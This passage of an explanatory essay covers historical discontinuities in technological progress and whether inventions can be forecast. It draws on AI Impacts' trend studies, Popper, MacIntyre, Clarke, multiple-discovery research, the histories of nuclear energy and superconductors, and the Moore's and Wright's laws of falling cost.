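Grace observes that there would have been no jump if rockets had improved only as fast as aeroplanes, because aeroplanes would have been just as fast by the time a rocket could cross the Atlantic. But rockets were improving much faster, and people could see it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) lists a German V-2 that reached an altitude of 85 kilometres in 1942 and another that reached 174.6 kilometres in 1944. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket can travel twice as far along the ground as it can climb straight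 up, so the 1944 rocket had a potential range of about 350 kilometres. Since range grows with the square of speed, a rocket would need to be only about 2.7 times as fast to cross the Atlantic.

An analyst in 1945 could have done this calculation on a single sheet of paper. It gives the size of the jump and shows that the sign to watch is the range of the best rocket. It does not give the year, and some well-informed people doubted that the jump would come soon. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, told senators in December 1945 that an accurate rocket with a range of 3,000 miles was a very long way off, but the R-7 flew farther than that twelve years later.

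### One determined backer

In the 1850s the fastest ships took about nine days to carry a message from New York to London. Land telegraphs already carried messages almost instantly, and anyone could see that a cable under the Atlantic would do the same. But people doubted whether engineers could lay one and keep it working.

According to Grace, the American businessman Cyrus Field led five attempts in nine years to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic. The first failed in 1857 and the next in 1858. A second attempt that year succeeded, and New York held a parade, but the insulation deteriorated and the cable soon failed. The public lost confidence, and Field could not raise the money for another try until 1864, when the British financiers Thomas Brassey and John Pender helped him. In 1865 the ship Great Eastern paid out more than a thousand miles of cable before the line snapped and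 the end sank. Field issued a new prospectus, formed a new company and succeeded in 1866.

Grace suggests, from a quick reading of the history, that Field may have brought the telegraph forward by years, but she doubts that he changed the size of the jump by much. Ships improved so slowly that a cable laid ten years later would have been almost as far ahead of them. A determined backer may therefore decide when a jump happens, but its size may depend largely on the technology and its slowly improving rival.

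This makes the timing hard to predict from a trend, but outsiders had other evidence. Field had to publish a prospectus to raise money, and the Great Eastern was too large to leave port unnoticed. In early 1866 an observer knew that only one of the four earlier attempts had connected the continents at all, a base rate of 25 per cent. The observer had reason to estimate higher, because the promoters had learned from their failures and the new cable was about twice as heavy as the 1858 one.

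The second cable also shows that the size of a measured jump may have little to do with how much it surprises people. It carried messages so much faster than the first cable that it was 1,335 years ahead of the trend, even though the first had already raised the record. Yet many people greeted it calmly. They had been hearing about an Atlantic telegraph for almost a decade and thought it was overdue.

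Governments can hide concentrated spending, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, probably far more than anyone had ever spent on explosives research. An outsider who knew about the spending would have had a strong reason to expect something unusual.

### Records nobody was chasing

In March 1918 Germany began shelling Paris with the Paris Gun, while the German front line was still more than 100 kilometres away. Parisians first thought that an aircraft too high to see was bombing them. *Paris Gun*, an entry in Encyclopedia Astronautica, gives the weapon's length as 34 metres and its weight as 125 tonnes. It used 180 kilograms of powder to throw a 120-kilogram shell up to 131 kilometres, but only 7 kilograms of the shell was explosive. Three of these guns fired 351 shells in about five months and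 killed 256 people.

The shells set an altitude record of about 40 kilometres, but the gunners wanted range. With no air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees peaks at a quarter of its range, so a range of 131 kilometres implies a height of more than 30 kilometres. Grace thinks such a weapon may have been feasible for some time before 1918. Armies had no use for one until the German army wanted to frighten a city.

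Although the gun clearly shot higher than other guns, its altitude jump of 227 years over all earlier objects depends heavily on which balloons one counts. Grace puts the previous record at about one mile, but AI Impacts lists a balloon at 7,280 metres in 1803, and meteorologists were sending unmanned balloons well above ten kilometres by the early 1900s.

Before the war, a good artillery engineer could have estimated how far a gun might shoot if its designer sacrificed everything else for range. The gap between that estimate and the existing record would have shown that a large jump was possible, but not that anyone would pay for one, and the decision to build the gun was a military secret.

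The George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931 with a span almost twice as long as any before it, may have a similar explanation. Grace is unsure why it was so far ahead, but notes that it connects New York City with New Jersey and has become the world's busiest bridge for motor vehicles, so few crossings were as valuable. Its engineer, Othmar Ammann, also relied on a theory that the weight of a long deck helps keep it steady. This let him leave out the stiffening trusses used on most long suspension bridges and make the deck only 12 feet thick. The span was about 350 times the deck's thickness, compared with the usual 60. The public had years of notice because a bridge across the Hudson could not be built in secret.

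### New phenomena

Nuclear fission and the copper-oxide superconductors of the 1980s each let engineers use a physical effect that earlier devices had not used. The trend in chemical explosives contained no information about the energy in an atomic nucleus, so no method of extrapolating it would have predicted the atomic bomb. Once such an effect is discovered, there may be a period in which specialists can foresee the jump. That period was short for the bomb. Grace notes that by the time physicists understood a weapon was possible, building one was already worth a huge effort.

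Not every important discovery leads to a jump. Grace looked over a list of scientific breakthroughs and estimated that about 70 in the twentieth century were as significant as these, though probably few of them led immediately to a new capability. The eight trends in her sample closest to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps.

### Sudden adoption without sudden progress

A new technology can abruptly replace an old one even when both improve by small steps, because people's choices depend on one another. It does not need to be ten times better than the old one, although business writers sometimes claim it does. Loch and Huberman (1999) show how such an abrupt change can happen in *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion*, using a model in which people choose repeatedly between an old technology and a new one. Both improve gradually, people are unsure how well each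 performs, and each becomes more useful as more people use it.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose the benefit a person gets from a technology is its own quality plus 4 points multiplied by the share of people who use it. The old technology has a quality of 10, so it is worth 14 to each person while everyone uses it. The new technology has a quality of q, and with almost no other users it is worth only q. It becomes the better choice once its share of users exceeds:

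critical share = (14 − q) ÷ 8

At q = 10, the old and new technologies are equally good in themselves, and half the population would have to switch before switching made sense for anyone else. This critical share falls to one in eight at q = 13 and to zero at q = 14. If q rises from 10 by half a point a year, the new technology may have almost no users for most of eight years and then quickly gain nearly all of them, even though its quality improves no faster in the year of the changeover than in any other.

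Between q = 6 and q = 14, the population can settle on either technology and stay there. Loch and Huberman therefore find that the better technology will not necessarily win. Because people misjudge quality, enough of them may try the new technology by chance before q reaches 14 that the rest follow. The switch comes sooner if the new technology improves faster and later if the system resists switching. People may adopt the new technology before it performs as well as the old one if resistance is low, or long afterwards if resistance is high.

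The number of current users is a poor guide for forecasters here, because it may stay close to zero until just before the change. The quality of the two technologies and what keeps people from switching are more informative. But chance affects the timing even in the model, so a forecaster who knew everything else still couldn't predict it exactly. Real populations are less uniform than the model's, and if some people care little about what others use, they will switch early and give a warning.

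Adoption can also accelerate when barriers to a new technology fall. *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (2026) summarises work on this by the management scholars Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor. In their account, a new technology may have to wait for complementary parts, infrastructure or skills, while improvements elsewhere may prolong the life of the old one. Different combinations of these two conditions produce four patterns of replacement. In one, which they call the "illusion of resilience", the old technology looks safe for a long time because the new one faces barriers, then quickly loses its position once they fall. High-definition television sets, for instance, were of little use to viewers until broadcasters made programmes for them. Observers can often see these barriers and follow their removal, so this kind of changeover gives more warning than one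 that depends on chance.

### Whether effort makes progress smooth

AI Impacts conjectures that progress is smoother in the qualities people care about most. This depends on people taking easy gains as soon as they become possible. If the argument is right, a forecaster who wants to find large jumps should look at neglected qualities.

The race between the liners fits well. From 1841 to 1909, when shipping lines competed hard for the Blue Riband, new records came often, and only one, set by the steamship Oregon in 1884, reached ten years ahead of its trend. After aeroplanes took over, the record attracted less effort and progress became more uneven. There were jumps of 19 years in 1938, 25 in 1945, 19 in 1973 with Concorde and 21 in 1974 with the SR-71, an American spy plane. The fastest crossing by a subsonic airliner, in 1979, used an aircraft from 1965 and seems to have been barely planned,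 so a crew could perhaps have set the record years earlier.

AI Impacts considers this only weak support for the argument, and gaps in the records are another reason for caution. People keep better records of contests they care about, and a missing record or two can make steady progress look like a jump. The researchers found no records at all for the fifteen years before Concorde.

The strongest objection comes from the same history. Shipping lines had competed for speed for about eighty years when an aeroplane beat their best ship by a factor of four. Their effort had used up the easy improvements to steamships, but not those available from a different machine. Similarly, armed forces cared a great deal about delivering weapons quickly, and aircraft designers worked hard at it, but a missile still jumped about 500 years ahead. The argument seems to hold for refinements of one technique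 and to fail when a rival technique appears.

Optimisation may also smooth progress on a general measure but not on a narrow one. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend in sending a short message across the Atlantic. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no jump of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015 in the amount of information a system can carry multiplied by the distance it carries it. (The page contains known errors, which the researchers think are unlikely to affect this conclusion.) Telegraph engineers improved their systems over ever longer distances, so the Atlantic cable was one more step on the general measure, but none of the earlier progress counted on the narrow measure because no cable had yet reached the other side.

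Electronic components make a harder test, because many manufacturers compete to sell them and buyers can compare their specifications directly. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) uses about 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues to track the level that the best 1 per cent of products reached each year in 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. It counts a gain of more than about 26 per cent as a substantial advance. Of 63 episodes of substantial advance, 49 lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the total improvement.

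Commercial competition therefore does not guarantee steady progress. But the findings weaken the argument less than they first appear to. The researchers chose periods that begin with a large gain, and such periods will tend to have a high share of their improvement in the first year. The gains may also be small by the previous section's standard. For a capability that usually improves by 5 per cent a year, a 26 per cent gain is less than five years of progress. Each capability is also only one of a component's many qualities, so the value of the whole component could still improve smoothly.

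M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether market conditions helped predict the next advance. They added twenty indicators, including measures of competition between manufacturers, to a forecast based on each capability's own history, and the forecasts got worse.

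## Whether an invention can be predicted before it is made

Before physicists discovered fission, nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from the trend in explosives. Some philosophers think this kind of ignorance is logically unavoidable. They reason that nobody can know what a discovery will be before someone makes it, so nobody can predict the inventions that depend on it.

### Popper's argument

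The philosopher Karl Popper published *The Poverty of Historicism* in 1957. His targets were theories, Marxism above all, that claim to have found laws of history and to foretell its next stage from them. He called such theories historicist, and he wrote in the preface that he could now refute them on strictly logical grounds. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out the argument in five steps:

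1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Therefore historicism aims at something impossible, and it collapses.

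After 1945, few people would dispute the first step of Popper's argument. The argument depends mainly on the second step, which he defends briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could fully describe next year's discovery would already have made it.

Popper admitted that this was not a proof. He published a longer argument in 1982, in *The Open Universe*, which concludes that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he inferred that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. This does not rule out predicting what another society will learn. In 1946 American physicists could predict much of what Soviet physicists were about to learn, because the Americans had already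 learned it.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people do not have now, then they do not have it now, but this doesn't establish that any such knowledge is coming. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know answers they don't know. The professor has not shown that the exam contains any questions whose answers the students don't know.

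The objection is correct but of little use to a forecaster. The article itself accepts, based on the historical record, that people will probably discover a great deal that nobody now anticipates. A forecaster needs to know how much a particular invention depends on undiscovered facts. An engineer in 1945 already had nearly all the physics needed to predict the intercontinental missile, while a chemist in 1930 lacked the most important part of the physics needed to predict the atomic bomb.

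Popper also left more room for forecasting than his slogan suggests. He distinguished a conditional prediction, "if X happens, Y will happen", from a prophecy, "Y will happen". Astronomers can turn conditional predictions into dated prophecies of eclipses because the solar system, unlike societies, is isolated, stable and repetitive. Ordinary mechanics supported the conditional prediction that the transatlantic speed record would leap once a rocket could cross the ocean. To date the leap to 1957, a forecaster also had to guess what governments would fund and how quickly engineers would solve their problems.

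Popper also thought that historicists confused trends with laws. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. He did not deny that trends are useful to watch.

### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, took up the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) and illustrated it with a story he credits to Popper. Somebody in the Old Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a companion asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the forecaster has just invented it by describing it.

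In *Tempering predictions of progress*, Ballor quotes MacIntyre's conclusion that the prediction of "radical conceptual innovation is itself conceptually incoherent". The claim is limited to radical innovation. MacIntyre does not count the flying machine as radically new, since anyone who knows what a bird and a machine are can combine the two ideas. Ballor makes the same allowance for Bill Gates's predictions, in a speech, of progress in speech recognition, touch screens and tablets that read handwriting, because all of these combined concepts that people already had.

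This exception may cover most technology. The laser, for example, combined mirrors with an effect that Einstein had described in 1917. MacIntyre offers no test for when a combination of old ideas becomes radically new, so the argument is difficult to apply to inventions that have not yet appeared.

The story of the wheel also leaves out the difference between describing a device and making one. The Stone Age forecaster has the concept but not a wheel that turns freely under a load, and Babbage designed a computer in detail but never finished building it. Even after a device has been described well, building it may take decades, and someone who reads the description can reasonably predict that somebody will do that work.

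MacIntyre also argues from mathematics. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement in a sufficiently rich formal system, whether it is provable. MacIntyre infers that no computer program could pick out theorems that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. He then argues that nobody could rationally have predicted Alan Turing's work of the 1930s or the computing that grew out of it.

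The inference is weak. Church proved that no procedure gives the right answer in every case, but a forecaster needs to be right only in some cases, or more often than chance. MacIntyre's imaginary program needs to do no more than that, and Church's theorem does not rule it out. MacIntyre says that he has not offered a logical proof. He also concedes that if radical ideas are unpredictable, he cannot know that nobody will come up with a radical new theory of prediction, and he replies only that he can make no sense of the suggestion.

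### Predicting a function without the means

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments both concern the content of a discovery. Neither rules out predicting what an invention will do before anyone knows how it will work. Mises Wire gives the example of people at the beginning of the twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to make a set. They could say that viewers would watch distant events from home.

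Some inventions were predicted centuries before they were made. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* reprints a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962), in which the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quotes the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon. Bacon foresaw large ships that one man could steer, chariots that moved without animals and machines in which people would fly. He was right about what these machines would do, but he imagined a flying machine that beat its wings like a bird. Clarke calls the passage an act of faith more than of logic.

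Clarke's own forecasts were also partly right and partly wrong. In a talk from about 1970, he predicted that within ten years homes would have a console with a screen, camera, keyboard and microphone, through which people could exchange words and pictures with anyone. He expected them to use it to read newspapers from around the world and to call up any book ever printed by dialling a number of twenty or thirty digits. The function he described was close to that of the internet, but his date was too early by well over a decade, and people don't call up books by dialling numbers.

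A prediction that something can be invented deserves more confidence when nature already provides an example. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, though not how a person might. Teleportation is just as easy to imagine, but nature has no comparable example of it. An example in nature doesn't show when the invention will be made, since people had watched birds for thousands of years before the Wright brothers flew a powered airplane in 1903.

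### Several inventors at once

In MacIntyre's story, the wheel comes from one person's idea. But historians have found many discoveries that several people made independently, which suggests that the state of knowledge matters more than the individual. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* lists some standard cases: calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace), and the telephone (Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray). In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) collected 148 such cases and argued that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place.

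The sociologist Robert Merton developed the idea in the 1960s. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he suggests that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators work on the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes one of his examples, the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished that others later made without knowing of his work. Merton even proposed that every discovery is in principle a multiple, meaning one made independently by more than one person, and that discoveries made only once, which he called singletons, are the exceptions that need explaining.

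Critics reply, according to *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026), that this leaves singletons unaccounted for and neglects the education, focus and passion of the people who make discoveries. A simple model from the historian Derek de Solla Price answers part of the objection. Suppose that a number of discoveries are ripe, that researchers find them independently and at random, and that each discovery has m finders on average. The share of discoveries with exactly k finders then follows the Poisson distribution:

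share with k finders = (m^k × e^(−m)) ÷ k!

If m, the mean number of finders per discovery, is 1, about 37 per cent of the discoveries have one finder and 26 per cent have two or more. Discoveries with one finder would therefore be common even if no discovery needed a particular genius. The remaining 37 per cent have no finder during the period, so a forecaster can't treat a discovery as inevitable by a given date, even when it is ripe.

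Newer data do not fit the Poisson model well. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later authors cited the new papers instead of the old one. They found that breakthroughs usually had more than one finder, as Merton had thought, but that a few had far more than the Poisson model predicts. The paper compares this pattern with older lists, including 264 cases from Merton and 1,434 from the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, and concludes that multiple discoveries are not independent of one another.

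That conclusion weakens the case for inevitability a little. If researchers take up a problem because others have, five teams that reach the answer at the same time are weaker evidence than five that had never heard of each other. Two papers can also displace the same older work without having found the same thing. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) expresses scepticism about broad claims of multiple discovery and proposes looking at individual theorems. Two people are credited with inventing calculus, but a particular result within it may have been first proved by only one person.

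Even a complete list of multiples would be of limited use for prediction, because a multiple can be identified only after the invention has been made. Bell and Gray filed their papers at the patent office on the same day in February 1876. This is good evidence that the telephone was ready to be invented by then, but it could not have helped anyone in 1840, or even in 1875, predict whether people would talk over a wire. Ogburn and Thomas held that inventions are both inevitable and unknowable in advance, and Popper could have agreed with them.

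Ripeness can last much longer than a few months. Cavendish found what we now call Ohm's law in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827. But Cavendish kept his result to himself, so his contemporaries could not have known that the law was ready to be discovered. Observers have better evidence when several teams openly race for the same goal, as they did with the laser. Such a race usually gives observers a few years' notice, but the lists of successful multiples leave out the races that nobody won.

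### Clarke's two failures

Clarke describes two reasons why experts so often dismiss inventions that are later made. A "failure of nerve" occurs when the relevant facts are known but the expert refuses to accept the conclusion. A "failure of imagination" occurs when the vital facts are still undiscovered, and the expert reasons well from the known ones but does not allow that others might exist. Clarke considers the failure of imagination less blameworthy.

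Clarke's main example of a failure of nerve is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued shortly before the Wright brothers' first flight that a practical flying machine was out of reach. Clarke says the basic facts of aeronautics were available in the writings of George Cayley, Octave Chanute and others, but Newcomb lacked the courage to face them. Clarke makes the same criticism of the scientists who mocked space travel for years after Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, Robert Goddard and Hermann Oberth had worked out its principles.

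A lack of courage may not be the best explanation for Newcomb's doubts about flying machines. One of his arguments was that doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its wing area by four but its weight by eight, so a machine big enough to carry a person would be too heavy to fly. The geometry is right, but lift also grows with the square of speed, and a large machine need not be a magnified copy of a small one. A better engineer could have pointed out this mistake to Newcomb, so his case differs from one in which nobody had the facts.

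As an example of the failure of imagination, Clarke cites the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never know the chemical composition of the stars. In 1859, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to identify elements from the light they emit or absorb. Clarke does not blame Comte, because "no one could have imagined" the spectroscope, but this overstates the case. Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight in 1814. His observations were in print by 1835, and although nobody could interpret them yet, they turned out to be the evidence that Comte thought impossible to get.

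Clarke's two failures are therefore easier to tell apart in hindsight than at the time. When an expert calls something impossible, a forecaster can ask whether the expert has found a conflict with a well-tested law or has only ruled out the known methods, as Comte did.

In his talk of about 1970, Clarke used "failure of imagination" differently, to mean failing to see what an existing invention will do to society. He told of a chief engineer of the British post office who saw no need for the telephone because Britain had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer knew that the telephone existed, so his mistake was not due to undiscovered facts.

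### Whether Leonardo would be baffled

Clarke also sorted inventions into the expected and the unexpected. In the reprinted chapter he imagines showing modern machines to Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin. He thinks they would soon understand a car, a diesel engine, a steam turbine or a helicopter, although the workmanship would astonish them. A television set, a nuclear reactor, a radar installation or an electronic computer would, he thinks, baffle them, because nobody born before the twentieth century had the concepts to explain their parts.

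Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, calls this the "perplex the ancient" test. In The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, he applies it to inventions from the 45 years after Clarke's book. He counts genetically modified crops as expected because they are breeding by another method, and DNA fingerprinting as unexpected because its basis would take so long to explain. He sees the World Wide Web as the universal library people had long wanted, but finds no good analogy for virtual reality.

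Kelly argues that people expect an invention if they can picture it as a version of something familiar. He predicts that the most surprising inventions of the future will use forces that most people cannot see. By contrast, a pill could do almost anything, even make us invisible, without surprising us, because everyone can imagine swallowing one.

Kelly knows of no data behind Clarke's list and calls his own choices subjective. To study the question systematically, someone would have to take a list of inventions compiled without regard to how surprising they were, and search old books and journals for the earliest description of each.

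The test also measures whether people of the time could have known how to build a device, and they could have expected a device without knowing how to build it. Clarke says that the electronic computer would have been incomprehensible to anyone born before 1900, yet in the same chapter he says that modern computers work on principles that Babbage outlined more than a century ago. Both statements can be true, because Babbage would not have understood a transistor but would have understood very well what the machine was for. Television was also foreseen, although its components would have baffled Leonardo.

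An invention also isn't likely just because it is easy to imagine. Kelly notes that an ancient inventor would immediately understand the idea of teleportation, but that nobody knows how to do it even today.

### Nuclear energy, 1903 to 1945

Physicists knew that the atom held an enormous store of energy long before they knew how to release it. In 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy calculated that a radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical change, and perhaps a million times as much. But radium released its energy slowly and nobody could speed it up, so even an informed person in 1903 had no good reason to expect a bomb.

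After reading Frederick Soddy's work on radioactivity, H. G. Wells published the novel *The World Set Free* in 1914. In it, a scientist learns in 1933 how to release atomic energy, and airmen later drop "atomic bombs" on cities. Wells was right about the weapon's energy source, name and use, but his bombs keep exploding for days, and he made up the method of setting them off. He knew that measurements had shown how much energy atoms held, and he imagined that someone would find a way to release it.

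By 1932, physicists in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge had discovered the neutron, a nuclear particle with no electric charge, and had split lithium nuclei with fast protons. When a proton accelerated through 500,000 volts split a nucleus, the reaction released about 34 times the energy the proton had carried, but almost all of the protons missed. If one in 100 million succeeded, the reactions would release 34 units of energy for every 100 million put into accelerating the protons.

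In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". According to the Times report of the speech, he said that a single reaction might yield much more energy than the proton supplied, but that on average the process used more energy than it produced. He was right about the methods he was discussing. Arthur C. Clarke counts him among the failures of imagination and says he did not consider that a reaction might release more energy than it took to start, but the Times report suggests that he did.

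The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the report in London, was annoyed by it and within weeks had thought of a way round the problem. Because a neutron has no charge, a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and the reaction would continue without any further energy from outside. If each neutron leads on average to k more, the number in the nth generation is:

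neutrons = k^n

If each fission causes two more on average (k = 2), the eightieth generation contains about 10^24 neutrons, enough to split roughly half a kilogram of uranium. If k is 0.9, a thousand initial neutrons will have died out almost entirely by then. k also depends on the amount of material, because a small lump loses a larger share of its neutrons through its surface. Grace lists the critical mass, the amount needed for k to reach 1, among the features that may help explain why nuclear weapons arrived so abruptly.

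Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, and his specification described a critical size above which the material could explode. He did not know which element would work, and his early favourite, beryllium, does not. His forecast was conditional in Popper's sense: if such an element exists, a large enough piece of it will sustain a chain reaction. In 1936 he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

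Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had already split uranium in 1934 by bombarding it with neutrons, but did not realise it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but nobody followed this up. Szilard became discouraged after years of unsuccessful tests on other elements, and in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that there was no longer any point in keeping the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, whose atoms weigh about half as much as uranium's, in uranium they had exposed to neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split. When Szilard heard about this, he cabled the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

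In the spring of 1939 several teams showed in published papers that fission releases more than one neutron on average. From then on any physicist who read the journals could see that a bomb might be possible, so Clarke's claim that almost all scientists would have laughed at the idea up to 1940 is too strong. Many doubted that anyone could build a bomb, because only a rare form of uranium, uranium-235, seemed suitable, and separating it looked too expensive. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of it. Their figure was much too low, but it led the British government to take the project seriously.

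Secrecy then limited who could know about progress toward an atomic bomb. Researchers on the Manhattan Project watched the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. German nuclear physicists held prisoner in England had known about fission since its discovery, but when they heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, some at first refused to believe that the Americans had built an atomic bomb.

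The general possibility of atomic energy was known more than thirty years before the method, but this did little to help predict the date. After Hahn and Strassmann supplied the missing fact, the remaining steps took less than seven years, though Clarke thinks they might have taken most of a century without the war. Szilard's forecast was probably the most useful, because he specified what fact to look for. Anyone who had seen his patent would have known in January 1939 what fission might mean.

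### High-temperature superconductors, 1911 to 1988

Superconductors are a case where many experts thought an advance was impossible until somebody made it. A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury, which superconducts below 4.2 kelvin (4.2 degrees above absolute zero). Researchers then gradually found materials that superconduct at higher temperatures.

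In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published the explanation now called BCS theory, in which vibrations of a crystal cause electrons to attract one another and form pairs. According to Grace, physicists understood this theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. The theory's basic formula for the threshold temperature has no such limit in it:

threshold temperature ≈ 1.13 × θ × e^(−1/λ)

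Here θ is a temperature representing how fast the crystal vibrates, and λ is the strength of the attraction. With θ at 300 kelvin, the formula gives about 6 kelvin for a λ of 0.25, 28 for 0.4 and 46 for 0.5. The supposed ceiling came from further judgements about what values real materials could have. Many theorists thought that a much stronger attraction would make the crystal unstable. The formula is also an approximation for weak attractions, so it was unreliable for strong ones.

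In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found a copper-oxide ceramic that began to superconduct at around 30 kelvin. Grace points out that the discovery was surprising mostly for theoretical reasons. Earlier superconductors were mainly metals and alloys, and few people would have looked for a better one among ceramics. French chemists had already made closely related compounds without testing them for superconductivity.

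The temperature alone would hardly have surprised someone who ignored the theory and followed the trend. The previous record, set in 1973, was about 23 kelvin. From 1911 to 1973 the record rose by about 0.3 degrees a year, and at that rate it would have reached about 27 kelvin in 1986.

The next year, another copper oxide, YBa2Cu3O7, superconducted at over 90 kelvin, far above anything the trend implied. This time, specialists who had followed the work on the first ceramic had some reason to expect more. Paul Chu's team in Houston had found that squeezing the first ceramic considerably raised the temperature below which it superconducted. Chu and his colleagues in Alabama therefore replaced some of its atoms with smaller ones, to imitate the effect of pressure from inside the crystal. Physicists in Beijing independently found a similar material within weeks. By 1988 related compounds had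 raised the record to about 125 kelvin.

Chu could not have calculated 90 kelvin in advance, and physicists still do not agree on why these materials superconduct at such high temperatures. People learned from a sample, at the same moment, that this was possible and how to do it. Before 1986, the best available theory made informed people more confident that the search would fail, but afterward laboratories all over the world knew from a single example which family of materials to try.

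Grace wonders why researchers found the least surprising of these materials first. She guesses that there were many unremarkable ones, and that a material becomes famous only if people discover it before a more exciting one. If so, the tidy progression from 30 to 90 to 125 kelvin partly results from which discoveries people remember.

Theory later became a much better guide. In 2014 theorists in China calculated that a compound of hydrogen and sulphur would superconduct at between 191 and 204 kelvin under about two million atmospheres of pressure. The following year Mikhail Eremets's group in Germany reported superconductivity at 203 kelvin in compressed hydrogen sulphide, at a somewhat lower pressure. The calculation relied on crystal vibrations, a mechanism that physicists had once thought could not produce superconductivity above 30 kelvin. The prediction is consistent with MacIntyre's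 argument, because the theorists could specify the substance, pressure and temperature without a new concept.

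## How well technology forecasts have turned out

The theorists who predicted a superconducting hydrogen compound in 2014 worked from equations. Most technology forecasters have no such equations, so they either extend a trend or use their judgement. Trends are easier to test, because a researcher can pick any past year, ignore later data and see what the trend would have predicted.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

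Researchers now use "Moore's law" to mean more than the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) states it as an exponential fall in a technology's cost over time. Under Wright's law, cost falls with experience rather than time. In 1936, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled.

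- Moore's law: cost after t years = starting cost × e^(μt)
- Wright's law: cost = cost of the first unit × (total units made so far)^(−b)

Here μ is the yearly rate of change in cost, negative when the cost is falling, and b measures how quickly manufacturers learn. With b = 0.32, each doubling of total production multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), or about 0.8, so it falls by about a fifth, matching Wright's figure.

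The two laws have different implications for policy. If Wright's law explains why costs fall, a government can make solar panels cheaper by paying people to install them. If Moore's law does, panels will get cheaper at the same rate whether or not anyone buys more.

It is hard to tell from past prices whether Wright's law or Moore's law forecasts better. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested both laws on the records of 62 technologies. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law produces the best forecasts "but Moore's law is not far behind". *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size.

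This is probably because production tends to grow exponentially too. If b is 0.32 and total production grows by 30 per cent a year, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by about 8 per cent a year, the same forecast as Moore's law gives with μ at about −0.08. The two forecasts would differ only if the growth of production changed sharply.

### How far off a trend is likely to be

A trend on its own gives a single number for each future year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong that number is likely to be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift:

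log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + random shock

In this model, the cost each year starts from where it ended the year before, so the effects of a bad year are permanent. The cost has no tendency to return to a trend line, although a forecaster who fits a straight line expects it to. The best forecast starts from today's cost and applies the average rate of change.

Suppose that a forecaster estimates this rate from m years of changes and looks τ years ahead. The variance of the error in the logarithm of the cost is:

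variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, so a K of 0.15 means that the cost typically departs from its trend by about 15 per cent in a year. The τ in the brackets represents the shocks that build up before the date being forecast. The τ²/m represents the error in the estimated rate, which has a larger effect on longer forecasts.

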